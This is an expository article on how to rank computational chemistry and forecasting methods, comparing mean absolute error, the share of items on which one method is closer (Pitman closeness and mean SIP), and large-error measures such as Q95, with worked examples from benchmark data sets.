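With r = 0, the differences are about 1.4 times as spread out as the errors themselves. Positive correlation makes them narrower, down to 0.2 times at r = 0.98, and negative correlation makes them wider, up to twice the spread of the errors at r = −1. Pairing the errors 1 to 10 in different orders shows the effect:

| Order of B's errors | r | Items A wins | Items A loses | Average size of paired difference |
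|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbours swapped (2, 1, 4, 3, …) | 0.94 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Moved along by one (2, 3, …, 10, 1) | 0.45 | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Reversed (10, 9, …, 1) | −1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The error curves and the MAEs are the same in all four rows. As the correlation falls, the item-by-item differences get larger, but the number of wins shows no consistent trend. A wins five items at a correlation of 0.94 and also at −1. The correlation therefore indicates how much the two methods' errors differ on a typical item, but not which method will have the smaller error.

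Pernot and Savin's data contain similar contrasts. They compared an older and a newer correction for weak attraction between atoms, both added to the functional PBE0, on 41 reactions. The two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.98, and the MAEs were 2.3 and 2.6 kcal/mol. The average paired difference, calculated from the SIP, mean gain and mean loss, is about 0.6 kcal/mol, a quarter of the MAEs. They also compared MP2 with SLATM-L2, a machine learning method, on 6,211 molecules. These errors were essentially uncorrelated, and the MAEs were 1.31 and 1.26 kcal/mol. The average paired difference works out at about 1.3 kcal/mol, as large as the MAEs.

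These published correlations are between signed errors, while the formula above uses the correlation between absolute errors. In Pernot and Savin's simulations with several shapes of error distribution, a correlation of ρ between signed errors became roughly ρ² between the MAEs, so −0.9 and 0.9 gave about the same result there. This makes sense for errors centred on zero, because two methods that miss by similar amounts in opposite directions have similar absolute errors.

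Related methods usually have positively correlated errors because they share approximations. In the band gap comparison, the errors of all fifteen methods were positively correlated, with coefficients as high as 0.998. Methods that predict similar values for an item also have similar absolute errors on it. If two predicted band gaps are 0.1 eV apart, their absolute errors differ by at most 0.1 eV, whatever the true value is. Correlation between the methods' errors also affects how many items are needed to establish which has the lower MAE.

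Errors in the reference values can also make the errors of different methods highly correlated. If a measurement is badly wrong, every method appears to have a large error on that item. In the polarizability data, the lowest correlation between any two methods was 0.8. Most of the correlations weakened noticeably when Pernot and Savin removed eight molecules that Thakkar and Wu had identified as outliers. On a similar set of 145 molecules with calculated reference values, the errors of MP2 were slightly negatively correlated with those of the other methods. Pernot and Savin suggest checking for errors in the reference values whenever unrelated methods all have strongly correlated errors.

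Two methods whose errors are perfectly correlated also aren't necessarily equally good. Chemists often multiply calculated vibrational frequencies by a constant to correct for a known bias. Pernot and Savin point out that the scaled frequencies typically have smaller errors than the unscaled ones, even though the two sets of errors have a correlation of 1.

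## The case for ranking by average error, and what a smaller average does not promise

Two methods with the same MAE can differ widely on individual items. These differences don't matter to users who apply a method to many cases and care only about the total error, so they can compare methods by MAE alone.

### Average error as average cost

Suppose a laboratory uses calculated band gaps to decide which materials to make, and every 0.1 eV of error costs it €100 in extra measurements. An error of 0.2 eV then costs €200 and an error of 0.8 eV costs €800. When cost is proportional to error in this way, it is *linear*, and:

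average cost per item = cost per unit of error × MAE

A method with an MAE of 0.50 eV costs this laboratory €500 per solid on average, and a method with an MAE of 0.60 eV costs €600. The laboratory can ignore how the errors vary in size, because one error of 0.2 eV and one of 0.8 eV cost as much as two errors of 0.5 eV. It can also ignore which method is closer on which solid.

Because the MAE is an average over items, anyone can also combine MAEs from several test sets without the individual errors, which is not possible with medians or Q95 values. Savin and Johnson (2015), in *Judging Density-Functional Approximations*, tested functionals on molecular complexes, in which weak forces hold molecules together. The functional PBE had an MAE of 0.48 kcal/mol on one set of 49 complexes and 0.39 kcal/mol on another set of 66. Weighting each MAE by the number of complexes gives 0.43 kcal/mol, the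 MAE they report for all 115.

Another advantage is that the MAE always puts methods in a consistent order. Each method has one number on a given test set, so if A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, A is ahead of C. Counts of wins between pairs of methods do not guarantee this, and some ways of averaging can't even settle which of two methods is better. Savin and Johnson give an example with two functionals, B97-1 and BH&HLYP, whose errors they express as percentages of the reference values:

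| Functional | Average error, 35 complexes with hydrogen bonds | Average error, 80 complexes with weaker attraction | Average error, all 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B97-1 | 3.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| BH&HLYP | 5.6% | 6.8% | 6.4% |

BH&HLYP's average error over all 115 complexes is 3.7 percentage points lower than B97-1's, and reversing the subtraction changes only the sign. If we instead divide one method's error by the other's in each group and average the two ratios, the ranking depends on which error is the divisor. The average is about 1.2 either way, so whichever method's error is being divided looks worse.

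The difference between two MAEs is the average of the paired differences in absolute error, so researchers can test it like any other average. Pernot and Savin did this for PBE0 with the older and newer corrections for weak attraction. The MAEs of 2.6(4) and 2.3(3) kcal/mol look indistinguishable given their uncertainties, but the two sets of errors are so strongly correlated that the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

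### Nine sets of chemistry data

These advantages don't imply that the method with the smaller average error is closer on most items, let alone all of them. To see how often it is, Pernot and Savin took nine data sets from the benchmarking literature. They looked for data they could obtain that covered a range of properties and sizes and included both measured and calculated reference values. They aimed to illustrate their statistics, not to confirm or overturn the original studies.

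They computed the same statistics for every set, and used the bootstrap for the uncertainties because it assumes no particular shape for the error distributions. The last column below gives the range of SIPs they list for the method with the lowest MAE against its rivals.

| Property | Items | Methods | Reference values | Lowest MAE | Share of items it wins against each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
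| Atomization energy per atom | 222 | 9 | measured | B97-1 | 33–95% |
| Band gap | 471 | 15 | measured | mBJ | 49–86% |
| Enthalpy of formation | 469 | 4 | measured | G4MP2 | 73–89% |
| Reaction energy | 41 | 30 | calculated | compared within each functional | 54–95% |
| Interaction energy of molecules | 66 | 6 | calculated | M06-L with a tuned basis set | 62–89% |
| Dielectric constant | 23 | 6 | measured | DD-CAM-B3LYP | 76–90% |
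| Polarizability | 135 | 7 | measured | LC-τHCTH | 45–78% |
| Polarizability | 145 | 7 | calculated | – | charted only |
| Effective atomization energy | 6,211 | 3 | calculated | SLATM-L2 | 61–74% |

The 30 methods for reaction energies are ten functionals, each with three versions of the correction for weak attraction. The range compares the older version with the newer ones. The shares for dielectric constants come from 21 materials, because Pernot and Savin removed two for which every method had large errors.

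The highest share in the table is 95%, and only two pairs of methods reach it: B97-1 against BH&HLYP on atomization energies, and the newer correction against the older one when added to the functional RPBE. The average errors are far apart in both cases, at 0.85 against 4.8 kcal/mol for the first pair and 3.4 against 8.3 kcal/mol for the second. Even so, the better method loses on about 5% of the items, or roughly eleven of the 222 molecules and two of the 41 reactions.

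### Clear leads with few wins

Of the band gap methods, mBJ has a mean absolute error of 0.50 eV and HLE16 has one of 0.60 eV, a difference too large to attribute to the choice of solids. But mBJ's share of wins is 49%, with an uncertainty of two percentage points, which is indistinguishable from an even split.

If mBJ had the same mean gain of −0.44 eV and mean loss of 0.23 eV on 100 similar solids, it would reduce the total error by about 21.6 eV on 49 of them and increase it by about 11.7 eV on the other 51. The net reduction is just under 10 eV, or about 0.1 eV per solid. That is worth about €100 per solid to the laboratory in the earlier example, but it gives no reason to expect a better result for any particular solid.

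mBJ beats HSE06 on 52% of the solids, a larger share than it wins against HLE16, but its lead in MAE is only 0.03 eV, smaller than its lead over HLE16. Its mean gain and mean loss against HSE06 are nearly the same size, at −0.28 and 0.25 eV, and Pernot and Savin consider the choice between the two methods undecidable.

A method can have the lower MAE and still win on clearly fewer than half of the test items. On atomization energies, B97-1 has an MAE of 0.85 kcal/mol, compared with 1.09 kcal/mol for LC-ωPBE, a difference too large to attribute to the choice of molecules. But B97-1 is closer on only 43% of the molecules, with an uncertainty of three percentage points. Its MAE is lower because it wins by 1.1 kcal/mol on average and loses by only 0.44 kcal/mol. B97-1 wins even less often against CAM-B3LYP, but those two MAEs are too close to tell apart.

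### A much better method that still loses

G4MP2 is a composite method, which combines several calculations to approximate a more accurate and more expensive one. Pernot and Savin compared it with three density functionals on the enthalpies of formation of 469 molecules. An enthalpy of formation is the heat that a compound absorbs or releases when it forms from its elements. G4MP2 has by far the lowest MAE, 0.79 kcal/mol:

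| G4MP2 against | MAE of the other method (kcal/mol) | SIP | Mean gain (kcal/mol) | Mean loss (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3LYP | 4.0 | 89% | −3.7 | 0.52 |
| M06-2X | 2.71 | 83% | −2.5 | 0.82 |
| ωB97X-D | 1.85 | 73% | −1.7 | 0.62 |

B3LYP's MAE is five times as large as G4MP2's, but B3LYP is closer on about 52 molecules, assuming no ties. ωB97X-D is closer than G4MP2 on about 127, more than a quarter of the set.

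Anyone switching to G4MP2 loses little on those molecules, because all three mean losses are below 1 kcal/mol, the usual standard of chemical accuracy. The other method's absolute error can't be less than zero, so G4MP2 can't lose an item by more than its own absolute error on that item. Averaged over all items, loss share × mean loss therefore can't exceed G4MP2's MAE. A small MAE limits how much a user can lose on average by choosing a method, whatever the alternative, but it doesn't limit how often that method loses.

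A smaller average error also does not guarantee that every error is small. The original study of these molecules described G4MP2's MAE as its "accuracy", but Pernot and Savin point out that about 20% of G4MP2's errors exceed 1 kcal/mol and 5% exceed 2.2 kcal/mol.

The same unevenness occurs outside chemistry. *Practical Algebraic Parameter Estimation for Noisy Data via Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) introduces a method for recovering the unknown constants in differential equations from noisy measurements, and tests it on 25 systems. The new method does better than an established program, AMIGO2, over the whole suite, but its advantage is "concentrated rather than uniform" across systems. For example, at the highest noise level, it is more accurate than AMIGO2 on a model of HIV infection, while AMIGO2 or a third method, SHADE, does better on the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, which describe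 nerve signals.

### Errors that cancel

Pernot and Savin attribute the lack of consistent improvement in chemistry to compensating errors. A calculation usually involves several approximations, each with its own error, and the error in the result is the sum of these errors. If one is positive and another is negative, they partly cancel, so a better method that removes only one of them can give a worse answer.

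Suppose a crude method has two errors, a and b, and an improved method removes b completely. The absolute error is then |a + b| for the crude method and |a| for the improved one. If a is +3 and b is +2, the improvement reduces the absolute error from 5 to 3. If b is −2 instead, the improvement raises it from 1 to 3. If b is −7, the improvement reduces it from 4 to 3. In general, the improved method loses whenever b has the opposite sign to a and is less than twice as large as a in absolute value. Since both errors vary from molecule to molecule, an improved method can lose on some molecules even if it is physically sounder in every respect.

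Peterson and Dunning (1995), in *Intrinsic Errors in Several Ab Initio Methods*, calculated the energy needed to split a nitrogen molecule into two atoms, using larger and larger *basis sets*. A basis set is the collection of mathematical functions a calculation uses to describe the electrons, and a larger one should bring the result closer to what the underlying method can achieve. The approximation MP2 agreed well with experiment when the basis set was small, because the error from having too few functions offset most of MP2's own error. When Peterson and Dunning extrapolated to a complete basis set, the result was 11.6 kcal/mol too high.

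The results of two more elaborate methods approached the measured value smoothly from below and ended up 0.8 and 1.6 kcal/mol short of it. Peterson and Dunning also predicted that treating the innermost electrons more fully would bring both methods' errors below 1 kcal/mol and make MP2's error even larger.

Cancellation of errors can also help make a method popular. *Why the standard B3LYP/6-31G\* model chemistry should not be used* (Kruse, Goerigk and Grimme, 2012) analyses why B3LYP performs relatively well with a small basis set that many chemists use. B3LYP leaves out the weak attraction between unbonded atoms, while the small basis set makes molecules appear to attract each other too strongly. A chemist who corrected only one of these errors would lose the benefit of the cancellation. The paper proposes a scheme that corrects both.

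Some errors cancel for a physical reason rather than by luck. Chemists have known for about 30 years that certain functionals predict reaction barriers, the energies that molecules must overcome to react, much better when they use electron densities from the older Hartree–Fock method instead of their own. *Understanding density driven errors for reaction barrier heights* (2022) reports that with the Hartree–Fock densities, the error due to the density changes from negative to positive and cancels much of the error in the functional itself. The researchers had expected the density error to shrink, since the usual explanation was that Hartree–Fock densities are more accurate.

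*Unconventional Error Cancellation Explains the Success of Hartree-Fock Density Functional Theory* (2023) confirmed this with highly accurate densities for the reaction of hydrogen with fluorine. The functional's own error was large and negative, as theory predicts for bonds stretched in mid-reaction. Many reactions pass through such a state, so the cancellation may well recur. Someone who studies only reaction barriers could therefore have good reason to keep using the less accurate densities.

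Cancellation can also be deliberate. One of the nine data sets comes from Frank Jensen, who calculated the interaction energies of 66 molecular complexes with one functional and six basis sets. The largest basis set had an MAE of 2.5 kJ/mol, no better than a much smaller one from the same family. After Jensen tuned the smaller set to the reference data, its MAE fell to 0.90 kJ/mol, and it was closer to those data than the largest set on 89% of the complexes. Because of the tuning, a user may get a higher MAE on different molecules.

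### Following the average anyway

Someone who ranks methods by MAE can accept all of this evidence. The case for the average rests on total error, and a method can have the lowest total error without winning most of the items. Pernot and Savin object to inferring a consistent improvement from a smaller MAE, which a careful defender of the MAE would not do.

The case for ranking by average error is strongest when there are many new cases. The expected lead in total error grows in proportion to the number of cases, while the random variation around it grows only with the square root of that number. As a rough illustration, suppose mBJ had a 49% chance of beating HLE16 by exactly 0.44 eV on each new solid, independently of the others, and otherwise lost by exactly 0.23 eV. mBJ would then have about an 81% chance of the smaller total error over ten solids, and more than a 99% chance over a hundred.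 Real wins and losses vary in size, so the actual probabilities would rise more slowly.

For a single solid, mBJ still has the lower expected harm if harm is proportional to the size of the error, because 0.49 × 0.44 is greater than 0.51 × 0.23. But the user will see only one outcome, which is about as likely to be a loss as a win, so whether to choose by expected harm depends on how the user feels about risk.

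The assumption of linear costs is more demanding than it looks, because it requires the right unit as well as a straight line. Savin and Johnson imagine chain molecules in which a functional makes the same error, x, on every bond. A chain with n bonds then has an error of nx, and the average over chains of 1 to m bonds is:

average error = x × (m + 1) / 2

Adding longer chains to the test set raises this average without limit, even though the functional is no worse on any bond. They therefore prefer errors per atom for atomization energies. The choice of error measure can change the ranking. On 222 molecules, B3LYP had a lower MAE than B97-1 for total energies (4.0 versus 5.3 kcal/mol), but both had 0.8 kcal/mol per atom. In another of their test sets, B3LYP had the lowest average error in kcal/mol, while CAM-B3LYP had the lowest average percentage error.

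Some errors don't matter to a particular user. Someone who only compares band gaps between materials, for example, can ignore LDA's constant shift. When Savin and Pernot subtracted each method's mean error, HSE06 was closer than LDA on about two thirds of the solids, down from about 80%. If the user also ignores differences below 0.5 eV, HSE06 is ahead on only one solid in six and LDA on about one in eighteen, and the choice makes no practical difference on the rest. For that user, HSE06 may not be worth the extra computing time.

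The test items must also resemble the cases the user will spend money on. BH&HLYP has a lower average error than B97-1 on the 115 molecular complexes, but only 30% of those complexes have hydrogen bonds. If that share were above about 71%, and the average errors for complexes with and without hydrogen bonds stayed the same, B97-1 would have the lower overall average.

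## The case for ranking by how often a method is closer

Someone who needs the band gap of one solid will never see the total error over a hundred solids. For that person, how often a method comes closer may matter more than its MAE. The statistician Edwin Pitman proposed choosing in this way in 1937. Pitman was comparing *estimators*, which are rules for guessing an unknown number from a sample of data. Biau and Yatracos (2012), in *On the shrinkage estimation of variance*, state the rule as follows: if θ is the true value, estimate t₁ is closer than estimate t₂ when

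P(|t₁ − θ| < |t₂ − θ|) > 1/2

Statisticians call this criterion *Pitman closeness*. Pitman's probability is the share of possible samples in which t₁ is closer to a single unknown value, whereas the SIP is the share of test items on which a method is closer, and each item has its own true value.

### Advantages of counting wins

When we rank by MAE, we assume that an error of 2 is twice as bad as an error of 1, whereas counting wins requires only that a smaller error is better. Squaring every error can change which method has the lower average, but not which method wins an item. Dividing both methods' errors on a molecule by its number of atoms doesn't change the winner on that molecule either, though it erased B3LYP's lead over B97-1 in MAE.

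A few extreme errors also have little effect on the SIP. One item can change it by at most 1/N, which is less than half a percentage point on 222 molecules. A single error of 100 kcal/mol would add about 0.45 kcal/mol to an MAE on the same molecules, enough to move B97-1 from first place to fifth among the nine functionals that Pernot and Savin compared.

Yatracos (2011), in *Pitman's Closeness Criterion and Shrinkage Estimates of the Variance and the S.D*, gives an example in which rare large errors make the two rankings disagree. The task is to estimate a bell curve's variance σ², a measure of its spread, from n values. The usual estimators sum the squared distances of the values from their mean and divide by n − 1, n or n + 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives the lowest mean squared error. With five values, this error is 0.33σ⁴, compared with 0.36σ⁴ for dividing by n, but dividing by n gives the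 closer estimate in about 76% of samples.

This happens because dividing by n + 1 always gives the lower of the two estimates. Most samples of five values already give an estimate that is too low, and lowering it further makes it worse. A minority give one that is much too high. In those samples the lower estimate avoids the largest errors, which dominate a mean of squares. The disagreement fades as samples grow. Biau and Yatracos show that for large n, dividing by n is closer in a share of samples of about

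1/2 + 13 / (12√(πn))

which is 59% for 50 values.

Biau and Yatracos argue that mean squared error averages over all possible samples, whereas someone estimating a variance has one sample and cares how close that one estimate is. The same argument would apply to a chemist with one molecule. It is weaker than it looks, because the probability that one method is closer is also an average over samples, with each win scored as 1 and everything else as 0. The count suits a user who minds picking the less accurate method equally whatever the margin, but a user who minds a large margin more than a small one needs to know the margins too.

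Counting wins still adds information. Yatracos imagines two estimators, one that is closer 70% of the time and another that has a slightly lower mean squared error. Yatracos would choose the first, but someone who saw only the mean squared errors would choose the second.

### Ranking nine functionals

The SIP compares two methods. To rank a set of K methods, Pernot and Savin average each method's SIPs against all the others and call the result the *mean SIP*:

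mean SIP of method i = (sum of its SIPs against the other methods) / (K − 1)

The formula in their preprint divides by K instead of K − 1, but their results match K − 1. B97-1's SIPs against the eight other functionals sum to 4.91. Dividing by eight gives 0.61, the value they list, while dividing by nine would give 0.55.

These are Pernot and Savin's results for atomization energies on 222 molecules:

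| Functional | MAE (kcal/mol) | Mean SIP | Share of molecules on which B97-1 is closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B97-1 | 0.85(5) | 0.61(3) | – |
| CAM-B3LYP | 0.90(9) | 0.74(3) | 33% |
| PBE0 | 0.92(7) | 0.66(3) | 50% |
| LC-ωPBE | 1.09(10) | 0.65(3) | 43% |
| B3LYP | 1.18(9) | 0.57(3) | 53% |
| BLYP | 1.6(1) | 0.43(3) | 77% |
| PW86PBE | 1.6(1) | 0.49(3) | 59% |
| PBE | 2.8(2) | 0.30(2) | 81% |
| BH&HLYP | 4.8(2) | 0.06(1) | 95% |

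If there are no ties, the two SIPs for each pair of methods add up to 1, so the mean SIPs of any set of methods average one half. The nine values in the table average one half, within rounding. A mean SIP therefore shows how a method compares with the others in the set, but not whether any of them is accurate enough to use.

B97-1 ranks first by MAE but fourth by mean SIP, where CAM-B3LYP ranks first. CAM-B3LYP is also the only functional that beats each of its eight rivals on more than half of the molecules. B97-1's lead in MAE is weak evidence against CAM-B3LYP, because it is only 0.05 kcal/mol, and Pernot and Savin put the chance that CAM-B3LYP really has the lower MAE at 29%. When they resampled the molecules with the bootstrap, the order of the top three by MAE was unstable, but CAM-B3LYP's first place by mean SIP was stable.

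CAM-B3LYP is closer than B97-1 on 67% of the molecules, but on the others its error can exceed B97-1's by as much as 4 kcal/mol. Pernot and Savin attribute these large differences to a heavy tail in CAM-B3LYP's errors, meaning that very large errors are more common than one would expect from the rest of its results.

Jafari Jozani, Balakrishnan and Davies (2012) prove in *Some Pitman Closeness Properties Pertinent to Symmetric Populations* that if two independent estimators have errors with the same symmetric shape around zero, the one with the smaller spread is closer more often. It also has the lower mean absolute error, so the two rankings cannot conflict under these conditions. Real methods often break these conditions, but the rankings can still be similar. On the 471 band gaps, the same five methods lead by MAE and by mean SIP, in slightly different orders.

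### Narrow wins and heavy losses

Counting wins resists extreme errors only because it leaves out their size, so a win by 0.01 kcal/mol counts as much as a win by 10 kcal/mol. CAM-B3LYP's average loss to B97-1 is about twice its average win, which the SIP of 67% does not show.

Statisticians argued over this in 1993. In *Is Pitman Closeness a Reasonable Criterion*, Robert, Hwang and Strawderman (1993) concluded that people should use Pitman's criterion "very cautiously, if ever". They showed that it can conflict with choosing the estimator that has the lowest expected penalty for error. They also objected that it can depend on barely more than half of all cases, however bad the results are in the rest. Several other statisticians published comments alongside the paper. According to Yatracos, Casella and Wells hoped that use of the criterion would "finally cease", and Robert and colleagues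 agreed.

C. R. Rao defended the criterion by altering the probabilities in one of the paper's examples until one estimator was closer in all but one case in 10²³, while the other still had the lower expected cost. Rao wrote that Robert and colleagues might recommend the one with the lower expected cost, but "a shrewd businessman" might not.

For the estimator that almost always loses to have the lower average error, its advantage in a rare win must be about 10²³ times its disadvantage in a typical loss. Most people would ignore such a remote case, so Rao's example is a fair criticism of relying on averages alone. But it has little bearing on ordinary benchmarks. Yatracos notes that the win probabilities in Robert and colleagues' own examples were below 0.62, and CAM-B3LYP's share of wins against B97-1 is 0.67. At these levels a user will meet losses regularly, so their size matters.

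Rao, as quoted by Yatracos, advised judging estimators by several criteria, including Pitman closeness. He allowed a possible exception, which he considered rare, for a customer who already has a *loss function*, a rule that assigns a penalty to every possible error. This exception settles much of the dispute. A laboratory that pays €100 for every 0.1 eV of error has a loss function and should rank by MAE. A chemist who cannot say how much each error matters has a better reason to look at the count. Customers with a loss function may be less rare than Rao suggested, though, since anyone who says that large errors are much worse than small ones already has part of one.

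Users can also exclude trivial wins by counting only those that exceed a chosen margin, as Savin and Pernot did when they ignored band gap differences below 0.5 eV. The user then has to decide what size of error matters, whereas reporting the mean gain and mean loss beside the SIP leaves that decision to the reader.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose three methods have these absolute errors on three items:

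| Method | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A is closer than B on items 1 and 2, B is closer than C on items 1 and 3, and C is closer than A on items 2 and 3. Each method beats one rival on two of the three items and loses to the other. A user who always switched to the method that beat the current one would go from C to B to A and back to C.

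All three methods have an MAE of 2, so they tie when ranked by average error. But a circle can also form when the averages are far apart. If A's error on item 3 were 30 instead of 3, its MAE would be 11, but each pairwise comparison would still have the same winner.

Robert and colleagues called this the "most dramatic" of the criterion's paradoxes. Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Pitman closest equivariant estimators under multivariate scale and location—scale models*, point out that Pitman recognized the problem in 1937 and showed that the criterion could still select an estimator within certain classes. The circle cannot form among the variance estimators above, because they are all multiples of the same sum, and the larger of two multiples is closer whenever the true value is above their midpoint. Yatracos shows that if dividing by n − 1 beats dividing by n, and dividing by n beats dividing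 by n + 1, then dividing by n − 1 also beats dividing by n + 1.

Liu and Zhou studied estimators of several unknown numbers at once, such as the spreads of several measured quantities, judged by their combined error. They considered only estimators that rescale with the data when the unit of measurement changes. For a single unknown, one such estimator is closest. For several, they construct three estimators that each beat the next in a circle, and no estimator in the class is closest. One of the three treats the unknowns separately, another adjusts them jointly, and the third mixes the two approaches. Liu and Zhou recover a best estimator by requiring the same rule and the same adjustment factor for every unknown.

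Researchers cannot impose such restrictions on a benchmark, because density functionals come from many different designs, but they can check a table of SIPs for circles. CAM-B3LYP beats each of its rivals on more than half of the molecules, so it cannot be part of a circle, and it unambiguously ranks first among these nine by this criterion.

### Adding a method to the comparison

The mean SIP always produces an order, even when the separate comparisons form a circle. A, B and C above all have a mean SIP of 0.5. The drawback is that a new method can change the order of the old ones. Suppose three methods, X, Y and Z, have these errors on five items:

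| Method | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Mean SIP, X and Y only | Mean SIP, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | – | 0.8 |

X ranks above Y when they are the only two methods. Z is an improved version of X, with an error smaller by 1 on every item. When Z is added, X loses to it on all five items, while Y still beats it on two. Y now ranks above X, although the errors of X and Y haven't changed.

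Removing a method also changes the mean SIPs of the others. Without BH&HLYP, the weakest of the nine functionals and the one B97-1 beats most often, B97-1's mean SIP would fall from 0.61 to 0.57. Pernot and Savin warn that the mean SIP does not carry over to comparisons with methods outside the set. The MAE does not depend on the other methods in the set, and neither does the SIP for a particular pair, so a full table of pairwise SIPs stays valid as new methods appear.

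### Win rates for AI forecasting models

Developers of AI forecasting models use a score that is almost the same as the mean SIP. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) compared models on 100 forecasting tasks, such as predicting hourly energy demand or daily retail sales. Each task serves as one item, and a model's error on it is an average over many forecasts. The researchers report each model's average *win rate* against all the others, but they don't rely on it alone because it is insensitive to the size of the differences and changes as new models join.

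They therefore also report a *skill score*. On each task, they divide the model's error by that of a simple baseline, which repeats the values from the previous season. They limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that a few extreme tasks cannot dominate the average. They then take the geometric mean of the ratios (the Rth root of the product of all R ratios) and subtract it from 1. A skill score of 40% means the model's error is typically 40% lower than the baseline's.

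With a geometric mean, a ratio of 2 on one task cancels a ratio of 1/2 on another. As long as no ratio reaches the limits, the choice of baseline does not affect the ranking. This solves the problem Savin and Johnson found with B97-1 and BH&HLYP, whose ranking by average ratio depended on which functional was the divisor. The geometric mean of their two error ratios is 1.02 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, so BH&HLYP ranks slightly ahead either way.

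Shchur and colleagues obtained these scores for the six models with the highest win rates, using an error measure that also takes account of each model's stated uncertainty:

| Model | Average win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |

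The win rate and the skill score put the same three models on top but reverse the order of the other three. FlowState wins more often than TabPFN-TS, while TabPFN-TS reduces the error by more on average. A likely reason is that TabPFN-TS can use related information about the future, such as planned prices, and FlowState cannot. Large gains on some tasks raise the skill score more than the win rate. On the 42 tasks with related data that change over time, using this information raised TabPFN-TS's skill score from 34.1% to 42.5%.

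Shchur and colleagues also show that the win rate orders models in the same way as their average rank, provided that every model runs on every task. On a given task, a model's rank is 1 plus the number of models that beat it, so for M models:

average rank = 1 + (M − 1) × (1 − average win rate)

The same conversion works for the mean SIP when there are no ties. CAM-B3LYP's mean SIP of 0.74 among nine functionals means it ranked about third on a typical molecule, and B97-1's 0.61 means it ranked about fourth.

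The win rate differs from the SIP in counting a tie as half a win, whereas the SIP gives no credit for ties. Garg and Misra (2022), in *A Unified Study for Estimation of Order Restricted Location/Scale Parameters*, trace the same change to Pitman's criterion to Nayak in 1990 and Kubokawa in 1991, who wanted to allow for estimators that sometimes coincide. For any two methods:

win rate = SIP + (share of ties) / 2

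The difference is greatest for methods that always tie, like the two corrections that gave equal errors on all 41 reactions. Each has an SIP of 0 against the other, as if it had lost on every reaction, but its win rate is 50%.

Ties also matter in fev-bench because its rules create them. If a model has trained on data from a task, Shchur and colleagues replace its result with that of another model, Chronos-Bolt. They did this for Moirai-2.0 on 28% of the tasks, so it ties with Chronos-Bolt on all of them. Those ties give each model 14 percentage points of win rate against the other, while their SIPs can add up to at most 72%.

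*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, October 2026) uses both scores to compare methods, including general-purpose language models. Its 37,665 tasks come from simulations of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. In each task, a model receives data on how a quantity responded to past changes, then forecasts its response to another change, such as how electricity use responds to a new thermostat setting.

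Ashok and colleagues treat the skill score as the main result and use the win rate to compare models directly. The skill score measures how much a model reduces error relative to a baseline that repeats the last observed value. For single-number forecasts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.5% at its high reasoning setting, compared with 58.4% for t0-gamma, the best of the specialized forecasting models. Claude's typical error was thus about 28% of the baseline's, and t0-gamma's was about 42%. This lead could come from moderate gains on most tasks or very large gains on a minority, and the win rate helps to distinguish the two.

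## The case for ranking by the risk of large errors

Some users, such as those who simulate moving atoms, can tolerate any number of small errors but not a large one. Their programs calculate the force on every atom, move the atoms slightly and repeat this many times. Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) warn in *FP-DeErr* that a single large force error can make the atoms move wrongly or keep a calculation from converging. For such users, the frequency and size of each method's large errors matter much more than which method has the lower MAE or wins more items.

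### Tolerance shares and Q95

The *tolerance share*, C(η), is the height of a method's error curve at a tolerance η that the user chooses, so the risk of a larger error is 1 − C(η). The user can instead set the acceptable risk at 5% and find Q95, the smallest tolerance that covers 95% of the items.

Pernot and Savin recommended that benchmark studies publish Q95, because people can agree on a percentage more easily than on a tolerance. They chose 95% to match the intervals that thermochemists usually report. Q95 is also much less sensitive to a few extreme errors than the maximum error is.

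The choice of tolerance can decide the ranking. These are the tolerance shares for two of the functionals that Pernot and Savin compared on atomization energies per atom, each with an uncertainty of two or three percentage points:

| Functional | Within 0.25 kcal/mol | Within 0.5 | Within 1 | Within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM-B3LYP | 41% | 62% | 76% | 86% |
| B97-1 | 20% | 35% | 75% | 92% |

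CAM-B3LYP is far ahead at the two smallest tolerances, the two are level at 1 kcal/mol, and B97-1 leads at 2 kcal/mol.

Amirian and colleagues found a similar reversal among eleven machine learning models that predict the forces on atoms. The model UMA was within 0.01 eV/Å (electronvolts per ångström, a unit of force) on 15% of the atoms, compared with 5% for the older M3GNet. UMA's error was above 1 eV/Å on 2.7% of the atoms, compared with 10.8% for M3GNet. But UMA had the largest share of errors above 5 eV/Å of all eleven models, at 0.65%, and the highest MAE, at 0.56 eV/Å. Its MAE was only 0.12 eV/Å over the atoms with errors below 1 eV/Å, so the other 2.7% of atoms account for about four fifths of its total error. Some of the eleven models had trained on the test data, which favours them. On a second data set, more like UMA's training data, UMA was among the most accurate for atoms far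 from equilibrium.

### What the average implies about large errors

If a method's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero (a centred normal distribution), the MAE determines both Q95 and every tolerance share. For a standard deviation of σ, the average absolute error is σ × √(2/π), or about 0.80σ, and 95% of the errors lie within 1.96σ of zero. Dividing 1.96 by 0.80, before rounding, gives:

**Q95 ≈ 2.46 × MAE**

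When errors are normally distributed around zero, about 58% of them are no larger in size than the MAE. If two methods both have such errors, the one with the lower MAE also has the lower Q95 and a larger share of errors within any tolerance, so all three measures rank the methods the same way.

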